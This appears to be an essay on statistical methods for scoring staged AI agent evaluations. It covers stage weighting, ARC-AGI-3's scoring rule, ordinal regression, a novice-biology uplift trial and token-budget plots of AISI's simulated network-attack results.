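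Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, apply the objection to AI leaderboards that average scores from language-model judges. They say that treating those scores as interval data "produces systematic inversions in estimated effects". That is too strong as a general claim. Liddell and Kruschke showed that inversions can happen, but Kaiser and Lepinteur's results suggest that they are uncommon when the original difference is clear. The experiments by Katoch and colleagues estimate other problems with judges, such as favouring longer answers, and don't isolate how often unequal spacing changes a ranking.

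### When a step count is only a count

The dispute is easier to handle claim by claim, because an average can justify some statements and not others.

| Claim | What it relies on | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A's ten runs reached five more stages in total than B's | Counting | Yes, 34 against 29 |
| B finishes the task more often than A | One proportion | Yes, 3 runs against 0 |
| A gets further than C on average | The order of the stages | Yes, under every increasing scoring |
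| A gets further than B on average | The weights | Yes with equal weights, no with human hours |
| A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C | The weights | Yes with equal weights (0.5 against 0.3), no with human hours |

A count of steps is also a fair measure of output when the steps are interchangeable. If an agent processes 22 of 32 similar invoices, it has done about 69% of the work. The steps of AISI's simulated network attack aren't interchangeable, so the same figures don't mean that Mythos Preview got 69% of the way through the attack.

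The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models. Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, or 38% more, but this doesn't show that it was 38% more capable or that another six steps would be an equal advance. A rough test of such a claim is to imagine that the evaluator had split one step into three. If the claim would change even though the runs hadn't, it is as much about the evaluator's list of steps as about the model.

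### Where weights can come from

Equal weights are one of several options. The table applies four sets of weights to Models A and B and gives each score as a share of the maximum. Both the expert values and the hours are invented.

| Source of the weights | Weights for stages 1 to 6 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 57% | 48% |
| Human time (hours) | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 23% | 35% |
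| Expert value | 1, 1, 2, 6, 1, 1 | 53% | 39% |
| Position in the sequence | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 36% | 37% |

Equal weights are easy to understand and leave the evaluator little room to favour a model after seeing the results. But each stage's weight then depends entirely on how someone divided the task.

Weighting stages by human time largely removes that weakness. If an evaluator splits a four-hour stage into three parts, the parts still add up to four hours, and a run that passes all of them gets the same credit as before. The score also has an easily understood unit. Time horizons, which compare whole tasks by how long they take people, rely on the same idea.

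But hours of human work measure human effort. A stage may take a person four hours because it involves a lot of reading that a language model can do in a minute, while a half-hour stage may need judgement the model lacks. The estimates also depend on who does the work, since an expert may need a tenth of the time a competent newcomer needs. B's 4.15 hours is a legitimate average of hours, but treating it as an amount of capability requires a further argument.

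Expert values suit an evaluation with a specific purpose. In the table, the experts think stage 4 produces most of what a user wants and the last two stages only polish it, so their values favour A. For a dangerous capability, experts might put most of the weight on the stage where serious harm becomes possible.

Experts often disagree, but they may not need to settle on exact numbers. A beats B whenever

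0.3w₂ + 0.7w₃ + 0.1w₄ > 0.3(w₅ + w₆),

so a panel only has to agree on which side is larger. If its members can't agree on that, the honest result is that the ranking is open. It also helps if they commit to their values before anyone has seen the runs.

Evaluators who believe that later stages are harder but don't know by how much can weight each stage by its position, giving stage 1 a weight of 1, stage 2 a weight of 2, and so on. These weights still depend on how finely someone divided the task. Splitting stage 2, an easy early stage, into three parts adds 2 to the weight of every later stage. Model A then scores 48% and Model B 42%, which puts A back in the lead.

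Evaluators can also estimate the spacing of the stages from the results. The next section covers ordinal regression, which Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) recommend for this kind of data.

### ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a prominent benchmark that uses position weights. It consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out each game's rules and goal by acting in it. Each game is a sequence of levels, and the score combines how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs.

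ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rule in four steps:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline h by the agent's number of actions a, and square the result. The level score is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the agent didn't complete scores 0.
2. Multiply each level score by the number of the level, add up the results, and divide by the sum of all the level numbers.
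3. Cap the result at the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels.
4. Average over all the games.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves.

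The foundation gives early levels little weight because they teach the player how the game works and an agent can sometimes pass them by luck. It squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions to penalize agents that try everything. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. The foundation scores each level separately so that long levels don't dominate. In one game, level 6 takes about ten times as many actions as level 1, and adding up actions over the whole game would implicitly weight each level by its length.

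Here is the rule applied to an invented game with six levels, of which the agent completes four.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | (h/a)² | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
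| 6 | 60 | not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 6.46/21, or 30.8%. The cap is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 47.6%, so it has no effect here. If the agent had earned the maximum of 1.15 on all four completed levels, the weighted average would be 54.8% and the cap would reduce it to 47.6%. The agent completed 67% of the levels. Weighting levels by position lowers that to 47.6%, and the agent's wasted actions on levels 3 and 4 account for most of the remaining drop.

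The foundation's paper and its documentation apply the limit of 1.15 differently. The paper's formula limits h/a before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32 and give this game 31.6%. The documentation limits the squared value, and so does *VISTA* (2026), which presents an agent for the benchmark and describes the official scoring program. The paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum level score, so its formula is probably a mistake.

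Because the rule combines completion with efficiency, an agent that finishes a game can score less than one that gets halfway. An agent that completes all six levels but uses twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 28.6%. The foundation says its cap ensures that completing more levels always brings a reward, which is true when a single agent passes another level but not when different agents are compared.

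Low scores are especially hard to interpret. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In games with six levels, a model could get that score by passing level 1 at human efficiency in about one game in ten, or by using a little over twice the baseline number of actions to pass level 1 in half of the games.

For its own leaderboard, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and it calls the effect on scores negligible. The effect is negligible in absolute terms, because an agent slower than that would earn less than 4% for the level. On level 1 of a six-level game, that would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the game score. But if this happened in most games, 0.2 points would be a large share of the total for a model that scores 0.5% overall.

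In April 2026 ARC Prize changed both the baseline and the maximum level score. Until then, the baseline was the second-best human player and no level could score above 1. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, luck had too much influence on the old baseline, and one poor level could keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

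Under the new rule, an AI can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for a shortfall on others. ARC Prize's statement that a 100% score means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level is therefore not strictly true. In a six-level game, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first five levels needs only 0.625 on the last and hardest level to reach 100%, so it can use about 26% more actions than the human baseline there.

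A typical person wouldn't score 100% either. The baseline for a level includes only the players who completed it, and in some games many didn't. In ARC Prize's results for the public game sp80, two of twelve players finished all six levels. The best ten players completed 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 levels. Even with perfect efficiency, the caps would have limited their average score to 41%. With equal weights, the limit would have been 53%, the share of levels they completed.

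This supports part of a complaint by momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who accuses the foundation of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores. But momom2 overstates the problem by calling the result close to a pass/fail measure of whether an AI matches the best human. An agent at 80% of human efficiency gets 64% of the credit for a level, and one at 50% gets 25%. The pass/fail description is more accurate at the top of the scale, where the caps hide most differences between very efficient agents. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside the score to separate runs that score the same.

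Scores from before and after the change shouldn't be ranked together. The update also altered 15 of the games. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents another agent for the benchmark, leaves two rival systems out of its main comparison because their scores are based on different versions of the games and a different maximum score per level.

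## Statistical models for ordered outcomes

None of the weights described so far were estimated from the runs. Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by comparing only which runs got further, or by estimating the spacing between stages from how often runs stop at each one. Both methods measure something different from the average score.

### Comparing runs in pairs

The simplest method is to pick one run by each model at random and see which got further. Models A and B made ten runs each, so there are 100 possible pairs. B's three finished runs each beat all ten of A's runs, and B's other seven runs lose to all of them. A random run of B therefore beats a random run of A 30% of the time. Statisticians call this figure the *probability of superiority*, and the count of 30 winning pairs is the statistic U in the Mann–Whitney test. *Cliff's delta* is the share of pairs one model wins minus the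 share the other wins. Here it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in A's favour, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A and B never tie, but A and C do. A beats C in 64 of their 100 pairs and ties in the other 36, so delta is 0.64. A tie usually counts as half a win in the probability of superiority, which is then 0.82 for A over C.

Renumbering the stages doesn't change these figures as long as the order stays the same, and neither does splitting a stage if every run passes all of the parts or none. C beats B in 54 pairs, loses in 30 and ties in 16, but B had the higher average with equal weights, so the two methods disagree about which model is better.

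They disagree because a pairwise comparison ignores the size of a win. A's runs beat B's weaker runs by one to three stages, and B's finished runs beat A's by two or three, but every pair counts the same. B's 30% would not change if its three best runs had stopped at stage 5. The completion rate is more useful to an evaluator who cares mainly about the last stage.

Pairwise wins may also fail to produce a ranking at all. Take three more invented models with ten runs each:

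- Model D stops at stage 3 every time.
- Model E stops at stage 2 in six runs and stage 5 in four.
- Model F stops at stage 1 in four runs and stage 4 in six.

D beats E in 60% of pairs, E beats F in 64%, and F beats D in 60%, a cycle that can't occur when D, E and F are compared by their averages.

### The cumulative logit model

Most ordinal regressions work with *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A model that reaches a stage 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The *cumulative logit* regression describes the odds of reaching each stage:

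ln [ P(S ≥ k) / P(S < k) ] = η − cₖ

S is the stage a run reached, k is any stage from 1 to K, and P means probability. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that a run reaches stage k or further. On the right, η (eta) is the system's ability at this task, and cₖ is the *cutpoint* for stage k.

We can picture each run as having an unobserved amount of progress, equal to η plus random noise. The noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. A run reaches stage k if its progress is above the cutpoint cₖ. The cutpoints must increase with each stage, but the gaps between them can be any size, and the regression estimates them from the data.

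Suppose an older version of a model reaches the three stages of a task in 90%, 80% and 20% of its runs, and a newer version has twice the odds of reaching each stage.

| Stage | Older version reaches it | Odds | Cutpoint (older η = 0) | Newer version's odds | Newer version reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | −2.20 | 18 | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | −1.39 | 8 | 89% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 33% |

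The gap between the second and third cutpoints is more than three times the gap between the first and second, because many runs stop at stage 2 and few stop at stage 1. The newer version's η is ln 2, or 0.69. Analysts usually report the *odds ratio*, which is e raised to the difference in η, here 2. The newer version therefore has twice the odds of reaching each stage, but not twice the probability, which rises from 20% to 33% at stage 3 and only from 90% to 95% at stage 1.

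Dividing the task differently matters little in these models. If an evaluator splits a stage into three and every run passes all of the parts or none, the new cutpoints coincide and the odds ratio stays the same. The estimated gaps between cutpoints reflect where runs tend to stop, given the assumed shape of the noise. They don't measure how useful or dangerous a stage is, so they are not weights in the earlier sense.

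The regression gives a single odds ratio because it assumes that the ratio is the same at every stage. This is the *proportional-odds assumption*, and the results for Models A and B violate it badly. Both models always reached stage 1. At stages 2 and 3, the ratio of A's odds to B's is infinite because A always reached them. The ratio is 1.56 at stage 4 and zero at stages 5 and 6, which A never reached.

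Fitting the regression to these twenty runs anyway, by maximum likelihood, gives an odds ratio of about 5.5 in A's favour. The fitted probabilities of finishing the task are about 21% for A and 5% for B, but in the data A never finished and B finished three times in ten.

No choice of cutpoints would fix this. If one odds ratio holds at every stage, the model that is ahead at one stage is ahead at all of them, so the two curves of proportions can't cross. Reporting a single odds ratio therefore assumes that the curves never cross. The curves of A and B do cross, which is why their ranking depends on the weights. Ten runs each are too few to be sure that the true proportions cross, since three completions against none could be luck. Still, it takes little work to calculate the odds ratio at each stage before reporting one number for all of them.

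### The chance of passing each stage

A second regression follows a run through the task and looks at each stage in turn. Let hₖ be the chance that a run passes stage k, given that it got through stage k − 1:

hₖ = P(S ≥ k | S ≥ k − 1) = pₖ / pₖ₋₁

The vertical bar means "given that", pₖ is the proportion of runs reaching stage k, and p₀ is 1.

| Passed / arrived, by stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
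|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/10 | 0/4 | – |
| Model B | 10/10 | 7/10 | 3/7 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

B's chance of passing is 0.7 at stage 2, 0.43 at stage 3, and 1 at each of the last three stages. Stage 3 is its main barrier, and it finished every run in which it passed that stage. A passed stage 3 in every run, passed stage 4 in fewer than half, and never passed stage 5. The averages of 3.4 and 2.9 don't show these differences, which are probably the most useful thing a developer could learn from the twenty runs.

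The *continuation-ratio* regression puts these chances into a formula:

ln [ hₖ / (1 − hₖ) ] = aₖ + b

Here aₖ is how easy stage k is for a reference model, and b is another model's advantage over it. If b is the same at every stage, the curves can't cross in this regression either, because a model that does better at every stage can't fall behind later. To describe A and B, an analyst has to let b vary by stage, and the regression then adds little to the table.

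The figures for later stages come from fewer and fewer runs. B passed stage 6 in all three attempts, but a model with a 50% chance of passing would do the same one time in eight. Those three runs may also have been unusual, perhaps because B found a better plan early on or reached stage 6 with more of its budget left. It would therefore be risky to predict that B would finish 70% of its runs if someone helped it past stage 3, since the four runs that stalled there might stall again later.

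Starting agents from prepared states, as Phuong and colleagues did, makes up for the shortage of attempts at later milestones, but hₖ describes only runs that reached that stage on their own.

### Adding task difficulty and judge severity

Both regressions above describe one task with one set of marks. When an evaluation has many tasks and several judges, a model can get a low score because it had hard tasks or a strict judge. Katoch and colleagues propose a *many-facet Rasch* model for this case, from a family of methods that psychologists developed for exams. It amounts to

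ln [ P(S = k) / P(S = k − 1) ] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ (theta) is the ability of the system, δ (delta) the difficulty of the task, α (alpha) the severity of the judge, and τₖ (tau) the extra difficulty of getting stage k rather than stage k − 1. The gaps between the τ values can be unequal. Katoch and colleagues describe them as thresholds on the cumulative scale, but their formula compares each score with its neighbour, so the numbers aren't interchangeable with the cutpoints above.

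A model with one set of threshold values τ for all tasks suits a judge who rates every answer from 1 to 10. It doesn't suit milestones, because stage 3 of one task usually has nothing in common with stage 3 of another. The *partial credit model* gives each task its own τ values, but it needs more data because it has a separate value to estimate for every stage of every task.

Suppose one judge is stricter than another by 0.5 on this scale. The strict judge's odds of marking a run stage 4 rather than stage 3 are then e^−0.5, or 0.61, times the lenient judge's. If different judges marked Models A and B, this difference in strictness could reverse a small lead. Correcting for it works only if the judges' marks overlap somewhere. If the strict judge marked only A's runs and the lenient one only B's, no method can separate the effect of the judges' strictness from the difference between the models.

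If one judge marks everything, its severity is the same for all the models and cancels out of the comparison, but favouritism does not. Kerboua and colleagues' judge, for example, agreed with human labels more often on Gemini's runs than on Gemma's, which a single severity number can't describe. An analyst would need a separate term for each pairing of judge and model, and human marks or other judges to estimate it from.

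Katoch and colleagues estimated one such term, though from choices between two chatbot answers rather than from stage scores. The GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own maker by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of preferring them by about 1.5. They give no confidence interval for this estimate. Correcting for this and other biases changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. Their results table has no estimates of severity, so it is still unclear how much severity matters in practice.

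A Rasch model also assigns each system a single ability, so it rules out crossing curves on one task, as a single odds ratio does. Across tasks, it cannot represent a system that is better than its rivals at some kinds of work and worse at others.

### A randomised trial with novices

The most substantial use of these methods in AI evaluation so far is probably a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do practical biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked.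 Together, the five tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rates were so low that pass/fail scoring could provide very little information about AI's effect.

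They therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, leaving out the introductory pipetting task, and recorded the furthest step each person reached. This measures peak progress over eight weeks, treating each participant as a run. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the completion of molecular cloning.

The researchers then fitted a separate cumulative logit regression to each task to estimate an odds ratio for access to AI. The analysis was Bayesian, so it combined the data with a starting assumption, in this case a weak one. The probability that the odds ratio was above 1, meaning that AI helped people get further, ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across tasks.

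How much weight this deserves depends partly on when the researchers chose each analysis. They registered the trial before it began, and they registered the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the three core tasks | Pre-registered main outcome | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Completing each of the four later tasks | Pre-specified secondary outcomes | AI group ahead on three of four, none statistically significant |
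| Reaching one milestone in each of those tasks | Pre-registered | AI group ahead on three of four, none statistically significant |
| Success on a typical task, pooling all five | Chosen afterwards | 1.42 times as likely with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Furthest of the 22 steps | Exploratory, not among the listed pre-specified analyses | AI group ahead at 21 steps; probabilities of 80.9% to 96.4% |

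The ordinal result therefore comes from an analysis that the researchers describe as exploratory. They had a sensible reason for it, and the result may still be right, but being free to choose the steps and the method makes a favourable pattern easier to find. The lower probabilities are also modest. A figure of 80.9% leaves a 19% chance that AI made no difference or did harm on that task, which is roughly equivalent to a one-sided P value of 0.19.

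The count of 21 out of 22 is less impressive than it sounds because the steps are not independent. If they were, a count that lopsided would be almost impossible by chance. The same people appear in all four tasks, and everyone who reached step 5 of a task also counts at steps 1 to 4. A group that starts better will therefore stay ahead at every later step unless it does worse from there on. The first step in each task was also just the participant's own report of having started, and in three of the tasks the second was a request for materials, correct or not. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group was ahead at 16 out of 17 steps, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.

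To find out whether AI helped with the later work or mainly with getting started, it's better to use the stage-by-stage method. Hong and colleagues published percentages for the milestone and for completion, which convert into these counts:

| Task | Reached the milestone (internet, AI) | Completed the task (internet, AI) | Completed, of those at the milestone (internet, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49, 58 | 42, 53 | 86%, 91% |
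| Molecular cloning | 18, 22 | 14, 12 | 78%, 55% |
| RNA measurement | 7, 14 | 5, 8 | 71%, 57% |

In cloning and RNA measurement, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, but a smaller share of them went on to finish. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, and they then struggled with the last part. There is no sign that AI helped with that part, except perhaps in cell culture.

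The two groups' curves also cross for cloning. The AI group's odds of reaching the milestone were about 1.3 times the internet group's, but its odds of completing the task were only about 0.8 times as high. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a single odds ratio above 1 for cloning does not show that fewer people finished with AI.

Virus production is missing from the table because its milestone wasn't cumulative. In the AI group, 14 people completed the task but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four finished without it. The step analysis used a looser threshold for that step, which makes sense if the steps are to form a sequence. But the AI group was ahead at the looser threshold, while it was slightly behind on the original milestone (13.0% against 13.2%), the only one of the four where it was behind.

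The direction of the ordinal result is believable. It agrees with most of the pre-registered milestones, and in a pre-specified exploratory analysis of timing, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. AI probably helped these beginners get further into the tasks, especially in the early steps. The trial gives no good evidence that AI helped them finish the core sequence, but it doesn't rule that out. A new trial that registered the steps and the regression in advance would be a much stronger test. It would also need newer models, since the ones in this trial date from 2025.

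### Stopping when the most common score is clear

Ordinal regression can also help evaluators decide how many runs to make. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free software package from AISI that ends an evaluation once its results are precise enough. For pass/fail scores, it stops when the credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) around the success rate is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. It uses a different rule for ordered scores.

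The package fits a cumulative logit regression in which every test item has its own η, drawn from a common distribution. The regression gives the probability of each score on each item, and optstop averages these over the items. It then takes the most common score, the *mode*, as the thing to estimate. There are two ways to stop:

1. The interval for the mode is narrower than the chosen width, and the scores are reasonably concentrated.
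2. The package has a precise estimate of how spread out the scores are, even though no single score stands out.

It measures spread with *entropy*, H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ, where qₖ is the probability of score k and Σ sums over all scores. Entropy is zero when every run gets the same score and highest when all scores are equally likely. The first rule requires entropy below 80% of its maximum by default. The second requires an interval for entropy narrower than a tenth of the whole range. Neighbouring scores on a scale from 0 to 10 are a tenth of the range apart, so with a width of 5% the first rule in effect requires near certainty about which score is most common.

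The mode has the advantage of not depending on the distances between scores, but it discards most of the information in the runs. The modes of Models A, B and C are 3, 2 and 3, so A and C tie even though A never does worse than C at any stage. B's mode doesn't reflect its three finished runs. The mode is also unstable, because if one of B's four stage-2 runs had finished the task, B's mode would have jumped from 2 to 6.

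The entropy check doesn't catch this. B's runs fall into three groups of similar size, which gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. That is 56% of the maximum for seven possible scores, well within the 80% limit. Entropy ignores order, so groups of runs ending at stages 1, 2 and 6 have the same entropy as groups of the same sizes ending at 1, 2 and 3. The package's alternative regression for scores that form separate clusters also ignores their order.

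Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities also worry that a run that completes every stage may be rare and come late. Pilditch added a safeguard for rare successes. When estimated performance is below 1% of the scale, the package multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. A model that usually reaches stage 2 of 6 and completes all six once in a hundred runs is far above 1%, so the safeguard wouldn't apply. Evaluators could identify its most common stage long before they saw it complete all six.

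Pilditch tested the ordinal rule on a writing benchmark scored from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 200 prompts ten times each, at three limits on answer length. Pilditch ran all 2,000 planned trials at each limit, and the package recorded where it would have stopped. In these cases, stopping early would have saved between 57% and 92% of the trials and changed the mean score by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

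Pilditch replayed each of the three settings 15 times with the prompts in different orders, and checked whether optstop's interval at the stopping point contained the average score from the full run. It did in 0, 12 and 1 of the 15 replays, respectively. Pilditch explains that the intervals describe the mode, which can differ from the mean. In one setting, the mode was 1 point and the mean was 1.1. An evaluator can still calculate a mean from the trials optstop collected, but needs a separate interval for it.

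The replays would also have saved about 96% of the trials, well above the original 57% to 92%, so the savings depend a lot on the order of the prompts. None of the tests used milestones. The mode is harder to apply to Model B's runs than to a writing score that clusters around 7 or 8.

### When a table is enough

With one task and ten runs per model, a table of the stages reached is usually better than any regression. The cumulative logit fit to Models A and B estimates five parameters from twenty runs, even after merging the stages where no run stopped, and its estimated completion rates are still badly wrong. A regression with a separate effect at each stage is no better. Model A always passed stage 3 and Model B sometimes didn't, so A's estimated advantage at that stage is infinite unless the analyst adds an assumption that keeps it finite.

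Larger samples don't guarantee a good fit either. Pilditch fitted an ordinal regression to all three writing settings together, with 2,000 scores in each, and 7,982 of the 8,000 simulated draws triggered a warning that the calculation had gone wrong. He calls the estimates unreliable, but a simpler analysis that treated the scores as continuous ran without problems and ranked the settings in the same order.

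Regression is worth the effort when the data have a structure that a table can't handle, such as several judges with different standards, tasks that only some of the models attempted, or budgets that vary between runs. It also helps when there are many tasks with a few runs each, because regression can pool information across tasks. Reports should still give the proportion reaching each stage next to the odds ratio, so that readers can see whether the curves cross. The twenty stage numbers for Models A and B fit on two lines, and readers can use them to calculate every figure about the two models in this section.

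## Plotting progress run by run

The scores so far use only the stage each run had reached when it ended. If the evaluator also logs how many tokens a run had used when it passed each milestone, the same runs show how progress depends on the token budget. AISI plots its results on the 32-step network attack this way.

### One line per run

A plot of a single run shows tokens spent on the horizontal axis and the stage reached on the vertical axis. The line starts at 0, steps up whenever the agent passes a milestone, and stays flat in between. It never falls, because it records peak progress.

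Suppose Models A and B had a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The table shows the stage each of B's runs had reached at five points in the run.

| B's runs | 5M | 10M | 25M | 50M | 100M | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Gave up at 12M |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Gave up at 20M |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Gave up at 40M |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Ran out of budget |
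| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Ran out of budget |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Ran out of budget |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Ran out of budget |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | Finished at 26M |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Finished at 46M |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Finished at 80M |
| Mean | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | |

The bottom row is the summary line. If Sᵢ(t) is the highest stage that run i has reached by the time it has spent t tokens, and there are N runs, then

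mean(t) = [S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that suits pass/fail tasks better than milestone tasks. It plots a run at zero until the run first reaches its final score, and at that score afterwards. Taken literally, this would keep run 10 at zero until 80 million tokens and ignore the five stages the run had already passed. A milestone curve needs to show the highest stage reached so far. The paper presumably plots AISI's network attack this way, since it counts each milestone there as a separate submission.

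### AISI's figure for the 32-step attack

AISI's figure has one line per model, showing the mean number of steps completed against tokens used. A shaded band runs from the worst run to the best at each token budget. The news site The Decoder describes the May 2026 version, which has a logarithmic token axis up to 100 million and dashed lines for two models' best attempts. Labels M1 to M9 mark milestones, AISI's term for groups of steps.

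These results are from the text of AISI's April and May posts and a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Mean steps | Runs finished | Mean steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
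| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | not stated | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | not stated | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |

Kimi K3's average is one step higher than Opus 4.6's, but only because of one finished run. Kimi's other nine runs got slightly less far than a typical Opus run. UK AISI / CAISI report that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and the best two finished 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. If that average covers those 20 runs, the seven unfinished ones averaged 22 steps.

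Readers can find the total number of steps at any budget from the figure by multiplying the line's value by the number of runs. The lower edge of the band shows the worst run, and the upper edge first reaches 32 at the smallest budget that let any run finish the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished this task with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a figure that stopped at 10 million would have shown no finishes.

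The mean and upper edge don't determine how many runs finished. Ten runs with a mean of exactly 22 steps and an upper edge at 32 could include anywhere from one to six finished runs. (With six, the other four would average 7 steps.) AISI states the number in its text, but readers of the May post have to estimate the averages from the lines.

The band can also be misleading. Each edge depends on one run, but different runs may set it at different budgets, so the upper edge may not match the path of any single run. A best-attempt line solves that problem, although the best of ten runs isn't typical. The band isn't a confidence interval either, because extra runs can widen it but never narrow it.

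A line can even move when no run has made progress. In the April figure, AISI had 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, and several other models had fewer runs beyond the same point. Suppose an evaluator had stopped B's first five runs at 25 million tokens and continued the other five. B's mean would then jump from 1.9 to 2.4, because the five that continued happened to be further along. AISI marks the change in sample size with a vertical dashed line, which is good practice. It would be safer still to start a new progress line there, using only the runs that continue.

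### How stalls and jumps produce a smooth average

B's mean rises steadily from 1.1 to 2.9 as the number of tokens increases, but none of its individual runs progressed steadily. Seven never got past stage 2. The other three stalled for a long time and then passed several stages in quick succession. Run 9 was still at stage 2 after 25 million tokens, and it finished at 46 million.

The average is smooth because the jumps come at different budgets and each counts for only a tenth. The average is a sum of proportions at every budget, so a steep stretch shows that runs passed many stages around that budget, but not how many runs did so.

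Runs that did progress steadily could produce the same line. For example, ten runs could all move slowly from stage 1 to stage 2 and then towards stage 3, so that by 100 million tokens nine are at stage 3 and one is at stage 2. Their mean would also be 2.9, but none of them would be close to finishing. Here the band would show the difference, because its upper edge would be at 3 instead of 6. But the band wouldn't distinguish B from a set of runs ending at 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6, which has the same mean and band as B at 100 million tokens but one finished run instead of three.

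Curves that average over many tasks are smooth for a similar reason. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so each increase in budget lets the agent complete another group of tasks. The benchmark's score therefore rises smoothly even if success on each individual task is abrupt.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That describes the average of ten runs. All ten may have stopped at step 11, or some may have stopped at step 7 and others at step 15, and a developer would respond differently to each case. AISI adds that the curves don't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The individual run logs would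 show where each run stopped and might help explain why.

### Runs that end early

At 50 million tokens, B's ten runs stand at 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 3, for a mean of 2.6. Five have already ended, because B gave up on runs 1, 2 and 3 and finished runs 8 and 9.

An evaluator who drops the three runs that gave up gets a mean of 23/7, or 3.3. B looks better only because its worst runs are left out. Plotting software that averages only the runs still active at each budget introduces a different error, because it also drops the two finished runs and gives a mean of 11/5, or 2.2.

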